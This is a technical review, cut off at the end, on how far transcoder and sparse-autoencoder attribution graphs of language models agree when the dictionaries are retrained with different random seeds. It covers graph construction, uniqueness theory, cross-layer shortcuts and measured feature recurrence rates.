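# Reproducibility of attribution graphs across transcoders trained with different random seeds

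## Attribution graphs and what a new random seed changes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computes its answer to one prompt. Most of its nodes are *features*, which a second, simpler network has learned to pick out of the model's internal activity, and its arrows show how strongly one feature drives another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal parts, use these graphs to study, for instance, whether a model works out an intermediate step or recalls the answer directly. The second network's training begins with random numbers, so repeating it with a different random seed, the number that starts a computer's random generator, produces a different set of features and therefore a different graph. Reproducibility across seeds concerns how much the two graphs differ and whether the differences change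 the conclusions that people draw from them.

### Features and dictionaries

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. At every layer, attention heads carry information between the tokens' vectors. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons, then computes an update from each vector and adds it back. After the last layer, the model produces logits, one score for each token that could come next. Neurons are poor units of explanation because a single neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that set out the current method for attribution graphs, gives a likely cause as superposition, in which a model with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept across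 many neurons.

Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to undo the smearing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for building the graphs, write the general form as

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad h' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $h$ is a vector from inside the model, $z$ lists the activations of all the features (nearly all of them zero), and $h'$ is the vector that the dictionary, the full set of features from one training run, is trained to predict. Each feature has an encoder direction, its row of $W_{enc}$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, its column of $W_{dec}$, which it adds to the prediction when active. A dictionary often has at least 32 times as many features as $h$ has entries.

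The function $f$ keeps the list sparse. ReLU sets negative encoder scores to zero, JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest positive scores. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that the public TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. Li's "margin" is how far a feature's score must move before $f$ switches that feature on or off.

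The types of dictionary differ in their choice of $h'$. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), $h'$ approximates $h$ itself, so the SAE describes what the model represents at one place. This makes SAEs awkward to use for tracing computation through an MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain that an SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity to account for. Their alternative, the transcoder, predicts the MLP's output from its input, and so replaces the MLP with a wider layer that has few active units.

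A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one layer's MLP from that MLP's input. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so its prediction for any MLP is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones. On a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country by analogy, Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. Because the architecture changes the graph, a comparison of seeds has to use the same architecture throughout.

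Much of the evidence on seeds comes from SAEs and only partly applies to transcoders. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so a feature's encoder and decoder directions are in the same activation space. A transcoder feature's encoder direction is in the MLP's input space and its decoder direction is in the MLP's output space, so features from two runs can match closely in one direction but not in the other.

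### Building the graph for one prompt

A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of all its MLPs. It only roughly matches the original. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token agreed with the original's on half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each token) and its normalisation factors (the numbers by which the model rescales vectors between steps), and freeze both at the recorded values. They then add, at every layer and token, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. The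 corrections can be large. The biggest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% with about 235 features active per token.

After the freezing, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation rule, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give the version for per-layer transcoders, which in slightly lighter notation reads

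$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \,\bigl(d_s^{\top} J \, e_t\bigr).$$

The source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, and the target feature $t$ has encoder direction $e_t$. The weight of the edge between them is $a_s (e_t^\top J d_s)$, where the frozen Jacobian $J$ describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's position affects the residual stream at the target's position, through attention heads and the residual stream itself but not through any MLP. If the source has activation 4 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the edge has weight 2, which is the amount the source adds to the target's encoder score. Apart from bias terms, the weights of all the edges into a feature add up exactly to its score. For a CLT, the term in brackets becomes a sum over the layers the source writes to before the target reads. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph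 shows what the heads moved but doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so pruning comes next. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. Calling the resulting matrix $\bar{A}$, they add up the paths of every length:

$$B = \bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I.$$

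A node's influence is its entry in $B$ for the output logit or, when there are several logits, the average of its entries weighted by the logits' probabilities. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. It then prunes the edges the same way, with a cutoff of about 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. On one acronym prompt, raising the node threshold from 70% to 95% increased the graph from 27 nodes to 236.

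Several features in a pruned graph often do the same job, so in the last step a researcher groups them by hand into one box, called a supernode. For example, when the 18-layer model completes the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three push towards the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by decoder directions and by the graph's own edges, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They describe the grouping process as "inherently somewhat subjective".

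### The Dallas example

The running example is a graph that Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Using a CLT with 30 million features, they found that a supernode for Dallas drives one for Texas, and a supernode for the word "capital" drives one for saying the name of a capital. The Texas and say-a-capital supernodes together promote "Austin". The researchers concluded that the model performs a real two-step inference, alongside a shortcut that links Dallas to Austin without the Texas step.

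They then tested this interpretation on the original model. Setting the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual activation weakened the Texas features, left the say-a-capital features mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

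The tests show that the Texas features of this dictionary have the expected effect, but not whether another training run would have produced the same features. In an overview by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a Texas step in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but both the model and the dictionary differ from those tested here. The Dallas graph may well also be more robust than an average graph, because it was published as a successful example, and Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

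### Where the seed enters

Training a transcoder introduces randomness at two points, and a third step carries it forward. The first point is initialisation, where Ameisen and colleagues draw every encoder and decoder weight at random from a narrow range around zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that transcoder features without a close match among the MLP's own neurons varied more between runs and moved less from their random starting weights.

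Data order is another source of variation, since Ameisen and colleagues shuffle the training data token by token and got much worse dictionaries when they did not. A single seed number often controls both the starting weights and the shuffle, so "a different seed" can mean a change in either or both. Li's experiment on SAEs separates the two. Six runs start from different weights, and two more runs share their starting weights but use the data in different orders.

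Some features are dead, meaning they are never active on any input. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that TopK training produces many of these and name two remedies. AuxK adds a loss that trains dead features on the error the live ones leave, and the other remedy raises the encoder scores of dead features. Neither remedy adds randomness, but which features die depends on the starting weights and the data order, so the remedies can amplify existing differences between runs.

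Reseeding means retraining the dictionary with a new seed while the language model, the training data and all other settings stay the same. For a given prompt, the tokens, attention patterns, normalisation factors, logits and $J$ do not change, because they come from a run of the original model, which does not use the dictionary. The seed can affect the edge formula only through $a_s$, $d_s$ and $e_t$. An edge that runs directly from an input token to an output logit has no feature at either end, so its weight is the same in every unpruned graph. The features change, and so does every edge that starts or ends at a feature. The error nodes also change, because each dictionary misses a different part of the MLP outputs. Matching logits are not evidence of reproducibility, because the error nodes guarantee that the logits match even when the dictionary is badly trained.

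The same split holds for SAEs. Li writes the graph between SAEs at neighbouring layers as a matrix $W = EJD$, where $E$ contains the later SAE's encoder directions and $D$ contains the earlier SAE's decoder directions. A new seed again changes $E$ and $D$ but not $J$. Here $J$ also includes a linear approximation of the MLP, whereas a transcoder would replace the MLP with features.

Retraining the language model from a new seed is a different experiment from retraining only the transcoders. It changes the model's weights, and with them the attention patterns, the Jacobian and perhaps the mechanism itself, so two graphs could disagree because the two models solve the task differently. When only the transcoders are retrained, both graphs describe the same computation in the same model, so any disagreement comes from the transcoders.

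Few people have run the cleaner experiment at scale. Li had to train new SAEs because no public release offered a second seed. Training a CLT takes more compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate roughly 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, for 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for 5 million features on the 9B model. Each additional seed requires the same amount of compute again, which is probably why most of the evidence comes from SAEs on small models.

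### Four levels of agreement

Two graphs of the same prompt can match in their features, their edges and paths, their supernodes, or the conclusions a reader draws from them.

Researchers compare two dictionaries at the level of features by checking whether a given feature of the first has a counterpart in the second. The usual measure is decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Researchers often combine it with one-to-one matching, which pairs each feature with at most one feature of the other dictionary to maximize total similarity. A stable feature is one that reappears in nearly every reseeded dictionary, by a stated similarity rule. A counterpart must also be active on the prompt to appear in the graph. For example, a second run might contain an almost identical Texas feature whose score falls just below the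 TopK cutoff, so the second graph would have no node for that feature.

Edges in two graphs agree when they connect matched features with the same sign and similar weight. Edges can disagree even when the features match well by decoder cosine, because an edge also depends on the target's encoder direction, which decoder cosine doesn't measure. A path is a chain of edges, such as the one from Dallas through a Texas feature to a feature for saying "Austin". If any node in a path has no counterpart in the second graph, the path has no counterpart there either.

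Supernodes can be similar across seeds even when the individual features in them are not. Suppose one dictionary represents Texas with three features and another with five, and no feature in one group closely matches a feature in the other. If both groups take their input from Dallas and promote "Austin" to a similar degree, the simplified diagrams will look alike. Some of that similarity may come from the person grouping the features, who looks for a Texas supernode in one graph after seeing it in the other.

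Conclusions are the claims in a paper's summary, such as that the model reaches Austin by way of Texas, that a shortcut to Austin runs in parallel, and that swapping in California yields Sacramento. They can hold even if a new seed changes every feature, and they can fail even if most features match. If a second dictionary happened to have no good Texas features, error nodes would represent that step, and a reader of the graph might see only the shortcut.

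## Theory: what two seeds must share and what they may split differently

Some differences between two trained dictionaries do not affect any explanation built from them. For example, the order of features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may be feature 4,031 in the next, and renumbering them changes neither the model nor the graph.

The scale of a feature is also partly arbitrary. If we double a ReLU feature's encoder direction and encoder bias and halve its decoder direction, its activation doubles, but its output, which is the activation times the decoder direction, stays the same. The edges that leave the feature also stay the same, because the edge formula contains that product. The edges that enter it double, because they add up to the encoder score. Pruning uses each edge's share of the total input, which doesn't change, so the pruned graph keeps the same nodes and edges.

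With JumpReLU, the feature's threshold has to double as well. Under TopK, doubling one feature's score can push another out of the top $k$, so features can't be rescaled freely unless the rule corrects for scale. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction in a CLT for the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base by ranking features on their score times the norm of their decoder weights.

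A comparison of two dictionaries should use quantities that rescaling does not change, such as decoder cosine or the outer product $d_i e_i^\top$ of a feature's decoder and encoder directions. In an informal and explicitly preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) points out that the Jacobian of a ReLU layer is a sum of such products.

The sparsity penalty can also let two seeds differ in whether they duplicate a feature. Suppose one run replaces a feature with two identical copies, each with half the original decoder vector. The output stays the same, and so does a penalty proportional to activation times decoder norm. Olah found that transcoders with spare capacity learned duplicates under this kind of penalty, and used a tanh penalty instead. Because the tanh curve flattens out, two half-size features incur a larger penalty than one full-size feature.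 Ameisen and colleagues also use a tanh penalty for their CLTs.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Researchers in signal processing have long asked whether anything beyond order and scale can differ. Suppose that each data vector is $y = Aa$, where the columns of the dictionary $A$ are the true directions and the code $a$ has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Suppose also that someone who sees only the data finds another dictionary $B$ that explains it with equally sparse codes. $A$ counts as unique if every such $B$ is $A$ with its columns reordered and rescaled.

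Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave early sufficient conditions for uniqueness. Both dictionaries must satisfy the spark condition, which means that no two different $k$-sparse codes produce the same vector, or equivalently that every $2k$ columns are linearly independent. Every possible set of $k$ features must also occur in at least $k+1$ examples, with coefficients that are not accidentally dependent on one another. For a dictionary of $m$ features, this requires $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ examples. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, later showed that, with a larger sample, only the true dictionary has to satisfy the spark condition.

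The spark condition is mild, since a randomly drawn dictionary nearly always meets it if the vectors are long enough compared with $k$. The requirement for varied data is much harder to meet. For the public Pythia-70M SAEs, with 16 active features out of 32,768, the formula gives about $10^{60}$ examples, while Li lists their training budget as 8.2 billion tokens. That many examples would be sufficient, and uniqueness may well hold with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a real training run. Noise is less of an obstacle, because *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data, where any dictionary that fits equally well must be close to the true one.

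Theorems about SAEs use conditions closer to practice. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true directions minimise an SAE's loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input contains a single feature. The proof also requires that the SAE has enough features and that the true directions have no positive overlap. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not require the number of true features to be known, but assumes that each input contains only a few and that their directions are nearly orthogonal. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has over 200 active features per token, far more than the single feature per input in the first proof.

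Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to the question about seeds, because they compare two training runs with each other instead of comparing one run with the truth. They prove that two SAEs learn nearly the same dictionary and activations, up to order and sign, under three main conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input well.
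- Features that are active on the same input, or on any two inputs taken together, point in sufficiently different directions.
- The data shows features in enough different combinations, so that no two always occur together.

The remaining difference between the runs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues also prove that with some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different features on the same input. The decoder cosine between corresponding features in the two SAEs would always be 1, but their attribution graphs would have different nodes.

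A trained transcoder can fail to meet these conditions in several ways. Its reconstruction error may be large, as it was for Haiku's CLT. The MLP's outputs may not be sparse sums of fixed directions. Nelson and colleagues picture an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches, and two runs could place the patches differently. Some features also occur together in nearly all text.

Training can also fail to find the best solution. Nelson and colleagues tested this on synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Pairs of ordinary TopK SAEs matched with a mean decoder cosine of only 0.61, even though the data had a true dictionary to find. SAEs with signed activations, a penalty on overlapping features and a multi-step encoder reached 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same design scored 0.80, slightly below plain TopK's 0.81, despite having the lowest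 reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the optimisation is the cause.

Good scores on standard tests don't rule out this kind of failure. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but which still scored close to fully trained SAEs on several evaluations.

These theorems all concern sparse sums, so for a transcoder they apply at most to the decoder directions and the activations, which together make up the predicted MLP output. They do not determine the encoder directions, and every path through a feature depends on that feature's encoder direction.

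### Two bases for one activation

Two dictionaries can share no features and still both reconstruct an activation exactly. In three dimensions, for example, seed A might learn the three axes, while seed B learns $u = (1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$ and two directions perpendicular to it, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,1,-2)/\sqrt{6}$. To reconstruct the activation $u$, seed A uses all three of its features, each with coefficient 0.577, and seed B uses one feature, with coefficient 1.

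The cosine between $u$ and each axis is $1/\sqrt{3} = 0.577$, so the only feature that seed B uses here has no match above 0.7. The feature $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ does match the first axis, at 0.707, but it is inactive on this input and would not appear in seed B's graph.

Now suppose a logit reads the activation along the same direction $u$. Each of seed A's features has activation 0.577 and a readout weight of 0.577, which gives three edges of 1/3. Seed B has one edge of 1. The raw graphs differ, but if a reader groups seed A's three features into a supernode, both simplified diagrams show one edge of weight 1. Because the two dictionaries span the same space, it can make sense to compare subspaces as well as single features. Li uses a related idea to carry a graph from one seed's features to another's.

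The uniqueness theorems don't apply to this example, because they require every code to use fewer features than the dictionary contains. Here an input may use all three, so any basis can reconstruct it, and which basis is better depends on the rest of the data. On an input along the first axis, seed A uses one feature and seed B uses three, so data made mostly of single-axis inputs favours A, while data with many copies of $(1,1,1)$ favours B. Both seeds train on the same data, so they should usually learn the same basis. They are more likely to disagree when the two solutions have about the same training loss, or when training gets stuck at a worse solution.

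In a very similar situation, Olah trained a transcoder to compute the absolute value of each coordinate of a sparse random input. Without repeated data, it learned one feature for each coordinate and sign, which matches how the real function works. Olah then made the point $(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$ 5% of the data, and the transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this point and wrote all three outputs at once. The features for the three separate coordinates rotated so that they were no longer active on it. Whether such a feature formed depended on the product of the point's frequency and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Olah describes the effect at 5% as marginal, so different seeds seem likely to give different results there, though Olah didn't compare seeds.

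For an SAE, either basis is a fair description of what an activation contains. The choice of basis matters more for a transcoder, because it also models computation. If the first coordinate of the repeated point drops from 1 to 0.9, the real function lowers only the first output, but the extra feature lowers all three. Two transcoders can therefore match exactly on a prompt but imply different effects of changing one part of it.

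### The total that reseeding cannot change

In the three-dimensional example the edges differed but their total was 1 in both graphs. For per-layer transcoders a general version follows directly from the definitions. At a given layer and token position, let $y$ be the true MLP output on the prompt. The error node $\varepsilon$ is whatever the transcoder misses, so

$$y = \sum_i a_i d_i + b_{dec} + \varepsilon.$$

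Let $g$ be the vector that converts an MLP output at this layer and position into its direct effect on one logit, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads but not through any later MLP. Multiplying both sides by $g$ gives

$$g^\top y = \sum_i a_i\, g^\top d_i + g^\top b_{dec} + g^\top \varepsilon.$$

The left side depends only on the original model's run, so the right side has the same total for every seed. Suppose the bias is zero and the MLP's direct effect on the "Austin" logit is 2.0. Seed A might split this into feature contributions of 1.2 and 0.5 and an error of 0.3, while seed B might split it into feature contributions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 and an error of 0.5. The same holds for any other fixed linear readout, such as the difference between the "Austin" and "Dallas" logits.

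The features alone add up to 1.7 for seed A and 1.5 for seed B, and this difference of 0.2 equals the difference between the errors. If the errors have little effect on the logit in both runs, the features' total effects (with any bias included) must be close, even if the individual features match poorly. If the errors are large, the identity barely constrains the features, since even a transcoder that had learned nothing would satisfy it, with an error of 2.0 and no features.

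The identity provides a simple test of the software. If two unpruned graphs of the same prompt have different totals at some layer and position, someone has made a mistake, such as freezing different attention patterns.

Two graphs whose terms have the same sum can still differ after pruning. Pruning removes some of the terms, and it may remove different amounts from each graph. The influence calculation also uses absolute values, which can add up to different totals. For example, two features that contribute +3 and −1 to a logit have the same sum as one feature that contributes +2, but their absolute values add up to 4 instead of 2. The pair therefore gets a larger share of the logit's input, and everything else that points to the logit gets a smaller share.

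### Paths through a second transcoder

The total covers direct effects only. When a source feature $s$ acts on the logit through a feature $t$ in a later layer, the effect is the edge weight from $s$ to $t$ times the direct effect of one unit of $t$'s activation. Summed over all the active features $t$ in that later layer, it is

$$a_s\, g^\top M J d_s, \qquad M = \sum_{t\ \text{active}} d_t e_t^\top.$$

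Here $M$ is the later transcoder's Jacobian on this prompt, and $g$ now starts from that layer's output. The original model determines $g$ and $J$, but $M$ comes from the dictionary. Even if two seeds had the same source feature, its effect through the later layer could differ. The usual training loss penalizes differences between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output, but does not directly constrain $M$.

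When upstream components are correlated, matching features from two seeds can divide attribution between them differently. Suppose that two components, $p$ and $q$, each add 1 to the input of a later MLP and nearly always occur together in the training data. In seed A, an "Austin" feature has a weight of 1 on $p$ and 0 on $q$. In seed B, the corresponding feature has a weight of 0.5 on each. When $p$ and $q$ occur together, both features have an activation of 1. They also have the same decoder direction, so they match by both activity and decoder cosine. If the feature adds 2.0 to the logit, the path from $p$ contributes all 2.0 in seed A, while the paths from $p$ and $q$ contribute 1.0 each in seed B.

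Removing $p$ could distinguish between them, because it should switch the feature off if seed A's transcoder is right but only halve its activation if seed B's is. Olah proposes training transcoders to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output, which would pull both seeds towards the same $M$. This removed the extra feature in the absolute-value task. However, Olah expects superposition to blur the Jacobian of a real model, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

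### Which layer gets the credit in a cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder has a further freedom. Ameisen and colleagues define its prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as a sum over source layers, without a bias term:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Adding the error node gives the true output $y^\ell$, so the total direct effect of everything written to layer $\ell$ is again the same for every seed. However, the total from the features that read at layer $\ell'$ can differ between seeds. Suppose the MLPs at layers 5 and 9 have direct effects of 1.0 and 2.0 on a logit, with no error and no other source layers.

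| Direct effect on the logit | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Read at layer 5, written to layer 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Read at layer 5, written to layer 9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Read at layer 9, written to layer 9 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Total written to layer 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total written to layer 9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total from features that read at layer 5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Total from features that read at layer 9 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

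An attribution graph places each feature at the layer it reads from, and each outgoing edge combines the feature's writes to all layers. The graph therefore shows the quantities in the last two rows, which can change with the seed. To check the two rows above them, a reader would have to separate the edges by destination layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski define a measure of the fraction of a feature's decoder norm that falls on layers after the one it reads from. This measure could show how much two seeds differ in this respect. They applied it to public CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but used one dictionary for each model and so did not compare seeds.

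A per-layer transcoder is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) whose decoders to later layers are all zero, as *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) notes. A CLT could therefore always learn the per-layer solution, but the sparsity penalty may favour a different one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common penalties push CLTs to replace multi-step computations with single steps that give the same output.

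The reason is how the penalty measures a feature's size. Ameisen and colleagues join a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector, multiply its norm by the feature's activation, and penalise the tanh of the product. A feature that writes with norm 1 to each of four layers has a joint norm of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while the norms of four separate features with norm 1 add up to 4.

In a simple example model, the first MLP sets $u = 1$ when inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, and the second MLP sets $v = 1$ when $u$ and $x_3$ are both 1. A faithful CLT has one feature for each step. A shortcut CLT also has two features, but both read at the first layer. One is active when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and $x_3$ is 0, and writes $u$. The other is active when all three inputs are 1, and writes $u$ to the first MLP's output and $v$ to the second's.

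Both CLTs reconstruct every output exactly. When all three inputs are 1, the faithful CLT has two active features with a total norm of 2, and the shortcut has one with a norm of about 1.41. Their penalties are equal on every other input, so the shortcut has the lower penalty overall. Its graph has no step from $u$ to $v$. Setting $u$ to zero in the original model removes $v$, but the shortcut predicts that $v$ stays. The error nodes are zero because the reconstruction is exact, so they don't reveal this mismatch.

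*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports the same kind of failure in CLTs trained on a hand-built Boolean toy model, and preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour in real language models. Zhuo and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B-Base also fit the argument. The 36 layers of their CLT shared a budget of 360 active features per token, of which layer 3 received 13.8 on average and layer 36 received 0.90. They explain that early features can write to all later layers with little added penalty, and that the last layers get part of their reconstruction from earlier ones.

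The circuits may still be faithful despite this allocation. CLTs exist because several layers often strengthen the same direction, as with the seven Copenhagen features, and one feature is then a better description than seven. A feature that writes to many layers is a shortcut only if a later layer does something new with an intermediate result. Real models also have no known correct circuit to compare with, so when the two types of transcoder disagree, the per-layer one may have added a step that the model doesn't perform.

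Dictionary size limits shortcuts as well. If a model can combine any of 50 intermediate results with any of 20 conditions, 70 features are enough to represent the two steps separately, but a full set of shortcuts could need 1,000. A CLT probably has room for shortcuts only for common combinations. Olah adds that a transcoder can differ only so much from the real mechanism, because it predicts the model's true state one step at a time. That limit seems weaker for a CLT, whose early features can write to a layer many steps away.

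Every run uses the same penalty, so transcoders trained with different seeds may well learn the same shortcut, in which case their agreement would be no evidence that the circuit is right. The seed matters most where the faithful and shortcut solutions have about the same training loss. In the Dallas example, a CLT trained with another seed could reconstruct the MLP outputs just as well but divide the effect differently between the Texas route and the direct one. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, but it doesn't determine how much of the effect a new graph would assign to that step.

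## Experiments on features: how many recur across seeds, and which

The theorems allow two training runs to share almost all of their features or hardly any, so the actual rate has to be measured. For transcoders, the most direct evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The transcoders in each pair differed only in the seed for the starting weights. Each transcoder had 64 active features per token, from a dictionary of between about 32,000 and about a million features. They counted a feature as shared if the other run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder direction.

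| Features in the dictionary | Shared features | Percentage of dictionary | Percentage of activations | Percentage of shared features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% | 78% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% | 74% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% | 67% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% | 62% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% | 48% |

The third and last columns are calculated from the counts. The fourth column counts a feature once for every token on which it is active, so features that are active more often have more weight. A dictionary 32 times as large had only 2.2 times as many shared features, so the percentage of features that recurred fell from 30% to 2%.

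### Shared transcoder features and neurons

Most of the shared features were near copies of single MLP neurons. In Gemma's MLPs, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the neuron writes in opposite directions depending on the sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each of the layer's 10,240 neurons as two units, for a total of 20,480. A "neuron feature" is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above 0.7 with those of the same unit.

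The counts imply that between 89% and 94% of neuron features recurred in the other seed, depending on dictionary width. Among all other features, the rate was about 9% in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest. Neuron features probably recur because both runs learn to reproduce the same neurons. The MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so each neuron gives both transcoders the same target, whatever their seed.

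The largest dictionary had about 22,000 shared features, close to the number of neuron units. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that simply widening transcoders is not a promising way to find more consistent features. But the two numbers are close partly by coincidence, since only 10,500 of the 22,000 shared features matched a neuron.

The result also depends on how the transcoder was trained. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features had 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the shared features were not neuron features. The paper does not explain this group. The training code also made a difference. The JumpReLU runs came from a second codebase, and TopK transcoders from that codebase had 28,000 shared features, compared with 21,000 from the first codebase at the same width and $k$. Only 83,000 of the second codebase's TopK features were active at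 least once in a sample of about 200,000 tokens, compared with 259,000 in the first. If the shared features are all among the active ones, then about a third of the active features recurred in the second codebase, with either activation rule, and only 8% in the first.

Starting weights may explain part of that gap, because a feature that stays close to its random starting direction is unlikely to match anything in a run with a different start. In the first codebase, the encoder directions of features that did not match a neuron still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, compared with close to zero for features that did. In a JumpReLU run from the second codebase, most active features had moved far from their starting directions.

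Training can miss structure even when an exact solution exists. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary MLP to imitate layer 17 of the same model, with the same architecture and number of neurons, so an exact copy was possible. It recovered 72.6% of the neurons at the 0.7 threshold, and these tended to have the largest mean squared activation.

### Recurrence in sparse autoencoders

SAEs are similarly unstable in the same setting. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the layer-22 MLP, with 262,144 features and 64 active per token. Only 4.8% of the features recurred, compared with about 8% for transcoders of that size. Using a looser cosine threshold of 0.5 to identify neuron features, they found that 83% of these recurred, compared with 1.2% of the rest. SAE experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to which transcoder features recur, although the percentages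 vary a great deal.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) drew attention to the problem. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from different starting weights on the same data in the same order. They matched features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared between two seeds. For SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

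Adding more seeds reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique however many seeds one added.

Many of these unmatched features are easy to interpret, so interpretability doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur with another seed. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicts where the feature is active. The feature's nearest partner in the other run had an average cosine of 0.10 with it and was active on fragments inside longer words.

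Comparing two seeds shows whether a feature has a match, but not how likely it is to recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds, which let them estimate that probability for each feature. The SAEs read the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 and had 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. The estimate for a feature in one SAE is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a feature whose decoder vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

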